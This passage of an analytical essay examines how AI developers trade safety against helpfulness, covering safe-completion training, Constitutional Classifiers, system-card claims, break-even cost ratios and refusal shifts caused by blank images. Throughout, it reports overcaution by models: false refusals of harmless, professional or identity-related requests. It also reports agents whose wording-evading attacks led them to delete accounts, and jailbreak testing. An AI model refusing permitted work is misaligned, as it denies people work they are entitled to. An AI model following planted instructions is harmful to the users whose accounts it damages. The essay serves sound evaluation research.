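A separate classifier can move the curve if it has information that the model does not use. For example, it might check the finished reply for dangerous content. If the model and the classifier each have a d′ of 2 and make independent errors, the best combination of their scores has a d′ of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8.

A simpler system refuses whenever either the model or the classifier flags a request. If each alone refuses 84.1% of harmful requests and 15.9% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, together they refuse 97.5% and 29.2%, which raises d′ from 2 to about 2.5. Real errors overlap, so the gain would usually be smaller, and a classifier that only repeats the model's judgement would add nothing.

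### How safe-completions work

OpenAI trained its earlier reasoning model o3 either to comply with a request or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can go wrong. The model fully answered a neutrally worded prompt asking for technical details about setting off a firework compound from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding prompt asking for the same details. OpenAI says that refusal training has the model make a binary decision based on how harmful the prompt seems, which closely matches the threshold model.

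In safe-completion training, OpenAI judges the safety of the model's reply instead of the user's request. OpenAI first shows a reasoning model a request together with the written safety policy, and records its reasoning and answer. The model can answer in full, give a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, or decline with an explanation and safe alternatives. A judge model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples, leaving out the policy so that the model learns to apply it unprompted.

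The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and learns to produce those that earn a higher reward. For safety-related prompts, the reward is

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A serious violation of the policy has an s of 0, a fully compliant reply has an s of 1, and minor violations fall in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a useful alternative. The scores in this table are invented.

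| Reply to a dual-use request | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General answer, no violation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| More detailed answer, minor violation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation, and a bare refusal earns little even though it is perfectly safe. A possible weakness, shown in the last row, is that a reply with a minor violation can earn more than a fully safe one if the violation makes it helpful enough.

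### The controlled pair

Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. GPT-5 Thinking was safer and more helpful, but the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. A more capable model might follow a safety policy better regardless of the training method.

They therefore also trained two models with a set-up similar to that of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model: CE-Refusal, with refusal training, and CE-SafeComplete, with safe-completion training. The architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the training data were the same. If the two models differ by more than chance, the type of safety training is the likely cause.

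Human reviewers compared each pair of models on 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers per comparison. The reviewers did not know which model wrote each reply. They rated each reply's safety from 0 to 3, with 2 or more counting as safe, and chose the more helpful reply or declared a tie.

| Human judgement | CE-Refusal | CE-SafeComplete | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
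|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies judged safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The safe-completion model's lead in helpfulness is almost as large in the controlled pair (23 points) as between GPT-5 and o3 (24 points), which suggests that safe-completion training accounts for much of GPT-5's advantage on these prompts. The reviewers also preferred the safe-completion model in both pairs when they weighed safety and helpfulness together.

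The human ratings are especially valuable because OpenAI had changed its policy on illicit behaviour as well as its training. Under the old policy, models had to refuse requests for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether a reply would make harm materially easier, and models can give general information that the old one forbade. An automatic grader that follows the new policy could favour a model trained on it. The human reviewers never saw the policy, so their ratings are a more independent check.

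### Results by user intent

An automatic grader also scored each model's replies to about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts, with four replies per prompt. A classifier sorted the prompts by intent into benign, dual-use and malicious. Helpfulness scores ran from 1 for a bare refusal to 4 for a full answer, and counted only for replies the grader judged safe.

| Intent | CE-SafeComplete's safety | CE-SafeComplete's helpfulness |
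|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar to CE-Refusal | Small gain |
| Dual-use | Better | Small gain |
| Malicious | Similar overall | Gain of more than 1 point |

In the product comparison, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

The largest gain in helpfulness is therefore on malicious prompts, where a model that explains its refusal and suggests something safe scores higher than one that only says no. This is different from refusing fewer harmless requests, though it may make a better product. The small gain on benign prompts is closer to a measure of fewer false refusals, but Yuan and colleagues do not report a separate false-refusal rate, so we can't tell from their results how far it fell.

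Because helpfulness is counted only for safe replies, the two models' averages also cover somewhat different prompts. If a model gives unsafe answers to the most difficult prompts, those prompts drop out of its average, which may then be too high. This would probably have favoured CE-Refusal on dual-use prompts, where it was less safe. The human comparisons avoid this problem because they include every pair of replies.

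The safe-completion models' unsafe replies tended to be less harmful. Human reviewers gave CE-SafeComplete the lowest safety rating a third less often than CE-Refusal. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, the automatic grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison on these prompts, CE-SafeComplete was as safe as CE-Refusal and about half a point more helpful.

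However, CE-SafeComplete was slightly less safe than CE-Refusal on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor. A reward that tolerates minor violations might produce such failures.

### What a sweep of refusal training would add

Yuan and colleagues tested CE-Refusal at only one setting, but this matters less than in many papers because CE-SafeComplete did better on both human measures. Making CE-Refusal strict enough to score 0.90 on safety would presumably have made it even less helpful, so changing its threshold alone would not let it match CE-SafeComplete on both measures.

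But CE-Refusal may have been poorly tuned. Better refusal examples or a different weight on safety might have improved both of its scores. A sweep over such settings would show how much of the gap remained and which method is better for a developer who wants almost no harmful replies to openly malicious requests. The small loss of safety on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour suggests that refusal training could still be competitive on such requests.

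Yuan and colleagues also report no repeated training runs. The 3-point difference in safety is unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts were chosen, since it would be about three standard errors even if each of the 2,000 prompts counted only once. Chance variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found standard deviations of up to 2.5 points in harmful compliance between seeds. The 23-point lead in helpfulness is much less likely to be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that safe-completion training made the model more helpful at a similar level of safety, and weaker evidence that it made the model safer.

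### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) adds filters to a model without changing the model itself. One classifier screens each request and another screens the reply while the model is writing it. Their training examples come from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which Anthropic calls a constitution.

Human testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version, and none found a method that could get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical.

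Anthropic then built a version that refused far less. In an automated test with 10,000 adversarial prompts, it reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

A filter can only add refusals, so adding one is not strictly a Pareto improvement on the unfiltered model. Anthropic describes the 0.38-point increase in refusals as not statistically significant, but a symmetric 95% confidence interval that includes zero would also include an increase of 0.76 points.

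Still, lowering the refusal threshold in the model itself would probably have caused far more refusals of ordinary conversations. Suppose the unfiltered model refused 1% of them. If scores for attacks and ordinary conversations were normally distributed with equal spreads, lowering the threshold enough to cut successful attacks from 86% to 4.4% would raise that rate to about 68%. This estimate is very rough because real scores are unlikely to follow a normal distribution so far from the average. But the measured increase in refusals was more than 100 times smaller, so the classifiers almost certainly added information.

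The paper's two most impressive results come from different versions of the system. Human testers attacked the early version, but the low refusal rate was measured on the later one, whose safety result comes from automated tests. The figures therefore do not establish that either version had both the low refusal rate and the resistance to human attackers.

Most real conversations have nothing to do with dangerous chemistry, so the average over all traffic is a poor measure for the users most likely to be affected. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A professional chemist might find the system much less helpful than one would expect from the traffic average.

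In the same appendix, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions than smaller ones that were equally robust to attack. Changing the threshold cannot explain this, because it would have changed robustness too. The researchers conclude that many of the false alarms reflect the classifiers' limited ability and that larger classifiers could reduce them.

Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), describes a system that screens each reply together with the conversation that led to it. Classifiers that use little compute check all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The paper reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic and more than 1,700 hours of human testing. Both this rate and the earlier figure of 0.38 percentage points are low, but their ratio is a poor measure of progress. The 0.05%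 is the share of traffic refused, whereas the 0.38 points was an increase over an unfiltered model, and the samples come from different periods.

### When the rules change as well

A drop in false alarms can be hard to interpret, as Anthropic's later products show. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, and that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic later rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. The new version flags many fewer benign biology requests and, according to Anthropic, still generally flags harmful and dual-use research content.

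This improvement may come partly from a better classifier and partly from the new rules. If the new constitution permits a request that the old one forbade, answering it no longer counts as an error. To separate the two effects, Anthropic could run both classifiers on the same requests, labelled under one set of rules, and compare their false alarm rates when both catch the same share of harmful content.

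Comparing the Fable and Mythos models can also isolate the effect of safeguards on performance. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. The previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also shared a model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks.

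### Two earlier claims from OpenAI

OpenAI had claimed a better balance of safety and helpfulness before safe-completions. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues split the safety policy into small rules, had a grader model check each one separately, and used the results as part of the training reward. Their method had an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. Since F1 changes with the refusal threshold, an over-cautious baseline could close some of that gap just by refusing less.

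Guan, Joglekar and colleagues followed with *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), which introduced a method for training a model to reason about the written policy before it answers. They claimed that the method pushes the Pareto frontier outward, with more resistance to jailbreaks and fewer false refusals. Their main comparison was between OpenAI's o1 and other released models, including GPT-4o. It shows how o1 ranked, but the models differ in too many ways to isolate how much this training contributed.

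OpenAI also used deliberative alignment to train o3, the product baseline that safe-completions was later compared with. Reasoning about the policy did not solve the firework problem, because o3 still had to either comply or refuse. Safe-completion training kept the reasoning and added more kinds of reply, so its results are evidence for the added kinds of reply rather than for deliberative alignment as a whole.

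### What the newest system cards can support

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explicitly claims a Pareto improvement. A chart compares Astra with GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on safe handling of harmful requests and helpfulness on legitimate ones, and OpenAI reports that Astra is better than both. OpenAI ran the safety tests without its products' additional safeguards, so a stricter filter cannot explain the safety results.

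This supports the weakest of the three claims from the first section, that a model beats particular baselines. The baselines are earlier products, so the comparison cannot show which training change was responsible. OpenAI also built its main safety benchmarks around cases that existing models handled poorly, which can favour a new model.

| Claim | Baseline | Were scores matched or settings swept? | What the evidence supports |
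|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-completions, controlled pair | Refusal training in the same set-up | No | Better than one baseline, and probably better than a stricter or looser version of it |
| GPT-5 Thinking | o3 | No | Better than one earlier product |
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Same model without filters | Matched robustness across classifier sizes | Much safer for a small loss on ordinary traffic; larger classifiers discriminate better |
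| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 | No | Better than two earlier products on OpenAI's tests |

OpenAI may already have a way to run a sweep. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra so that the model's refusal boundary can be made more conservative for users flagged as potentially high-risk. Testing Astra at several boundaries would trace part of its trade-off curve. Even if GPT-5.6 has no such control, Astra's curve would show how many more false refusals come with each gain in safety.

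Results on harmful requests alone cannot support any of the three claims. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a model with GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate also refused 2% of legitimate security requests. Lowering its threshold for refusal could produce the same gain, but would raise those false refusals to about 18%, assuming the model's scores for harmful and legitimate requests are equally spread. Astra's Pareto chart makes such a large increase in false refusals less likely, but the harmless requests used for the chart may not resemble the work of security professionals.

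The evidence for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it adjusted both GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. This sounds like a threshold shift, at least for those requests.

SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, describes a large change in one such area in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It turned off the separate biology filters and asked an early version of the model for help with evading screening, and the model rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. With its production safeguards on, the model refused every request throughout.

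The update clearly improved the model's own safety on that task. It might have taught the model to recognise this kind of request, or made it more likely to refuse biology questions in general. Refusal rates on legitimate biology questions before and after the update would help show which happened. Without them, the result does not support even a weak claim of Pareto improvement.

Anthropic is more cautious in its recent system cards. For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it reports performance similar to that of its previous models and very low rates of over-refusal, with some regressions in discussions of suicide and self-harm. It describes Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8, with among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic does not claim in either case that the new model improved on both scores.

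According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to harmful single-message requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. That rules out a Pareto improvement over those models on these tests. The increase in undesirable answers could reflect a higher refusal threshold, which would also be expected to reduce refusals of harmless requests. But if earlier models already refused almost no harmless requests in the test, it could show little further reduction.

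Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in Claude.ai's system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that instructions like these mostly make models more likely to refuse. The over-refusal rate should therefore be measured in the same set-up as the improved safety score.

Outside researchers can provide this kind of evidence. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked Claude models to screen biological sequences and recorded how often they refused.

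| Model | Toxin sequences refused (95% interval) | Benign sequences refused (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% (73.8–88.3%) | 37.6% (32.7–42.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% (63.7–84.6%) | 6.6% (4.2–9.4%) |

The difference on toxin sequences could be chance, but the difference on benign sequences is too large for that. If Opus 4.8's threshold for refusing were lowered until it refused 82.8% of the toxin sequences, it would refuse about 10% of the benign ones, assuming equal spreads. That is far below Sonnet 5's 37.6%, so a difference in threshold alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

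The result does not establish that Opus 4.8 is safer, because screening sequences for hazards is protective work, and refusing to examine a toxin is not clearly the right response. A third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, engaged with every sequence but flagged none of the toxins.

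## When is a move along the curve still worth making?

Lowering a model's refusal threshold can be the right decision even though it is not a technical advance. If harmful answers do enough damage, a developer should accept some extra false refusals to prevent them. The acceptable number depends on how bad each kind of error is and how often each occurs.

### The break-even ratio

Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, C_H the cost of fulfilling a harmful request and C_F the cost of refusing a harmless one. The expected cost per request is

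π × C_H × (harmful-compliance rate) + (1 − π) × C_F × (false-refusal rate)

Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the harmful-compliance rate by ΔH and raises the false-refusal rate by ΔF. The change reduces the expected cost if π × C_H × ΔH is greater than (1 − π) × C_F × ΔF, or equivalently if

C_H / C_F > (1 − π)/π × ΔF/ΔH

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. The change is worth making only if a harmful answer is at least that many times as bad as a false refusal.

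In the earlier worked example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0 raised the model's refusal rate by 15.0 percentage points on harmful requests and 9.2 points on harmless ones. With 1% harmful traffic, the break-even ratio is 99 × 9.2/15.0, or about 61. Out of 100,000 requests, the change prevents 150 harmful answers and causes about 9,100 false refusals. That is probably a bad trade if the harmful answers are insults that the user could have written unaided, and a very good one if they help someone build a weapon.

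The share of harmful traffic matters as much as the severity of each kind of error. The break-even ratio is 5.5 when 10% of traffic is harmful and about 610 when 0.1% is. It would be only 0.6 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so counting errors on such a test greatly understates the drawbacks of strictness in real use.

Each further step towards strictness also prevents less harmful compliance for each false refusal it adds. Lowering the threshold again, from 0 to −0.5, prevents only 9.2 points of harmful compliance and adds 15.0 points of false refusals, which raises the break-even ratio to about 161. A developer who considers a harmful answer 100 times as bad as a false refusal should take the first step but not the second.

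A strict model refuses fewer harmless requests if it is better at telling them apart from harmful ones. For a developer who puts the cost ratio at 1,000, the best threshold refuses 56% of harmless requests when the model's d′ is 2, but only 8% when it is 4.

Choosing a classifier threshold implies a cost ratio, even if the developer never states one. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets the "optimal" threshold of a safety classifier by maximising Youden's J. This minimises the sum of the two error rates, which gives the lowest expected cost only if the cost ratio equals (1 − π)/π, where π is the share of traffic that is harmful. The rule therefore implies that a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a false refusal when 1% of traffic is harmful, and 999 times as bad when 0.1% is. The assumed harm of an answer should not grow just because harmful requests are rarer.

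The same paper offers a "pessimistic" threshold, set at the lowest score of any known harmful example so that the classifier catches them all. This rule doesn't limit false refusals. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) similarly notes that the threshold with the best F1 for classifying prompts may not minimise harmful answers at an acceptable false-refusal rate.

### Choosing strictness on purpose

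Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries. It expected the many false refusals to frustrate legitimate users, but accepted them because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

The decision was easier to justify because blocked queries went to a less capable Claude model, so false alarms did less harm: the user usually still got an answer. Anthropic also says that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months, so the realistic alternative was no access for anyone. The retrained classifier later reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

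Similar reasoning appears in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Claude should decline some tasks even if only 1 in 1,000 users, or 1 in a million, could use them to harm others. It can help with other tasks even if most users asking mean harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

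When a model must either answer or refuse everyone who sends a given message, the break-even ratio is (1 − π)/π, where π is the share of senders who would misuse the answer. Refusing because of 1 user in 1,000 makes sense only if that user's misuse is at least 999 times as bad as one false refusal. For 1 in a million, it has to be about a million times as bad, which is plausible for a weapon that could kill thousands of people but not for much else.

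The share of harmful requests can also differ between groups of users. Anthropic says it is reducing blocks of legitimate requests to Opus 5 and 5.5 partly by considering account trust signals. Suppose 0.1% of requests from trusted accounts and 5% from suspicious accounts are harmful. The break-even ratios in the running example are then about 610 and 12, respectively. A developer who considers missing a harmful request 100 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one should use the stricter threshold only for the suspicious accounts.

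### A blank image that makes models stricter

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports large changes in refusal that no developer seems to have chosen. The researchers tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, by sending the same written requests with and without a blank white image. The image was always the same, so it held no information about any particular request. They added no safety filter of their own.

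The table shows the rates without the image and then with it, on 100 prompts of each type. The borderline and harmful prompts come from OR-Bench. The first four models are commercial services and the others have open weights.

| Model | Ordinary requests refused | Borderline harmless requests refused | Harmful requests fulfilled | Break-even ratio at 1% harmful traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% | 280 |
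| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% | 670 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% | 380 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2% → 5% | 53% → 82% | 2% → 1% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% → 2% | 38% → 37% | 4% → 7% | – |
| InternVL3-8B | 1% → 3% | 48% → 55% | 5% → 2% | – |
| Pixtral 12B | 0% → 1% | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% | – |

The image made three of the commercial models much more likely to refuse borderline requests and somewhat less likely to fulfil harmful ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. Pixtral and LLaVA 1.5 7B became far less safe, with LLaVA's rate of compliance with harmful requests rising from 37% to 76%. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on borderline requests rose by 29 percentage points, even though it already complied with almost no harmful ones. The researchers ran that model themselves with no moderation layer, so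 a company's hidden filter cannot explain its result.

Zhang and colleagues call the change in the stricter models a threshold shift. A rough calculation of d′ supports this for Claude (2.1 without the image and 2.3 with it). For GPT-4o mini and Flash-Lite, d′ falls by about 0.4, which could reflect slightly worse discrimination or chance, since there were only 100 prompts of each type.

Being stricter about requests with images might be justified if people attach images more often to risky requests. A sensible rule of that kind would not depend on the colour of a blank image, but a black image raised Flash-Lite's refusal rate by 22 percentage points more than a white one of the same size. Telling the three stricter models to disregard the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase. Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored the blank image, but its refusal rate rose from 14% to 40% when a system message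 described any attached file as a meaningless placeholder and no file was attached.

The break-even ratios of 280 to 670 are much less certain than the refusal results because they depend on how many harmful answers the image prevented. For GPT-4o mini, it prevented only 5 out of 100, a drop that was not statistically significant. If the true figure were 10, the ratio would halve to about 340. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues prefer to report the two changes separately.

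The ratios also hold only if every harmless request is borderline. If only 5% are, and the rest are like the ordinary requests in the table, the ratio falls from 280 to about 14 for Claude and from 670 to about 34 for GPT-4o mini. Flash-Lite's falls only to about 220, because the image also made it refuse more ordinary requests. The trade could therefore be reasonable for a general assistant but very bad for a service that mostly answers questions about crime or self-harm.

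Zhang and colleagues write that a deployer who considers one harmful answer worse than several false refusals "may rationally accept the trade", provided they first know what they are giving up. That seems right, but a deliberately chosen threshold would be a better way to get the same strictness, because it would not vary with the colour of an image.

### Is the trade-off an artefact of scoring refusals?

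*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that the helpfulness agents supposedly lose to safety is "an artifact, not a price". Refusing to write dangerous text prevents the harm, because the harm is in the text itself. But when an agent deletes an account, the harm depends on whether the user authorised the deletion, which the command alone does not show.

They propose three separate scores:

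- Competence: the agent does what the user wanted.
- Restraint: it uses no more authority than the user granted.
- Resistance: it does not follow malicious requests or instructions planted by an attacker.

An agent scored only on whether it refuses or complies can look more resistant just by refusing more, which makes it less competent. The score also doesn't measure restraint, so an agent that tidies one folder gets the same result whether it uses access to that folder or to the whole account.

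Li and Zhao recommend least privilege, the computer security principle that a program should get only the permissions it needs. Software outside the model would check every proposed action against the user's permissions, then allow it, narrow it or ask a person.

Agents trained to resist planted instructions failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. One trained model also deleted accounts in 78% of a set of attacks whose wording avoided the usual warning signs, including one that the original model refused. No weighting of the two errors could justify a change that makes both more common. But these results are evidence that the training damaged the models' ability to tell attacks from harmless tasks, and better training might still face a trade-off.

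Whether the trade-off is real depends on whether a task has an answer that is both safe and helpful.

| Task | Is there a safe and helpful answer? |
|---|---|
| Say which household chemicals are dangerous to mix | Yes. Naming the combinations to avoid helps most people who ask and gives little extra help to the rest |
| Increase a patient's dose when the user has not said to what | Yes. The agent can ask for the dose |
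| Delete old files from one folder | Yes. The agent can use permissions limited to that folder |
| "Sort out my accounts", with no stated limits | Partly. Narrow permissions block useful actions and broad ones allow harmful mistakes |
| Explain how to grow a dangerous virus for a live vaccine | Not from the request alone. A vaccine developer and an attacker need the same instructions |

For the first three tasks, a score that counts only refusals can make a trade-off seem unavoidable when it is not. But models still have to learn the better behaviour, and in Plaut's experiments, training did not teach them the strategies that were both safe and helpful, even though such strategies existed.

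The conflict in the last task does not come from the scoring. Anthropic gives the vaccine example and describes how scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. If a legitimate researcher and an attacker send identical messages, a model cannot tell them apart from the message alone, however well it reads it. Information about the sender can distinguish them, and Anthropic's trusted-access programmes for biologists exist for that purpose.

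Li and Zhao accept that refusal works when the harm is in the output, so their argument does not cover the vaccine case. Even for actions, they leave open how to specify authority for open-ended tasks and how many legitimate actions a permission system may wrongly block, which are effectively false refusals. Least privilege could greatly improve the trade-off for agents, but it would not eliminate it.

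### Who has to agree, and who loses

A Pareto improvement reduces expected loss for any mix of traffic and any positive weights on harmful answers and false refusals. People should welcome it whether they consider a harmful answer 20 times or 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal. Those two groups would disagree about the threshold shift with a break-even ratio of 61, and measuring the model further would not settle their disagreement.

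They can also disagree about the Pareto improvement if they belong to different groups of users. A 1-point rise in the average false-refusal rate could come from a 50-point rise for 2% of requests, all from the same profession. Even when both average rates improve, one group can be worse off, as the security users were in the earlier example with separate thresholds for chemistry and security.

Fable 5's safeguards had this kind of uneven effect. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

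Refusal rates can also differ between groups in less obvious ways. Al Hasan and Biswas tested Llama 3.1 8B on harmless prompts about demographic groups from ToxiGen. It refused 8.6% of them overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who had only expressed pride in their Jewish heritage. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that false refusals also vary with the race, gender or religion of the persona in the prompt, although the choice of model and task mattered more.

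Whether a move along the curve is worth making can also depend on the user's language. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four safety-trained models with copies whose refusal mechanism had been disabled. A judge model chose the more helpful answer to harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts in English and five other languages. The safety-trained models lost more helpfulness in most of the other languages than in English, and in many cases they also gained less safety.

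Counting refusals by language would have missed much of this loss. On XSTest and the main OR-Bench set, the extra refusals in other languages were mostly close to zero. The safety-trained models answered the questions, but with less practical detail and narrower coverage.
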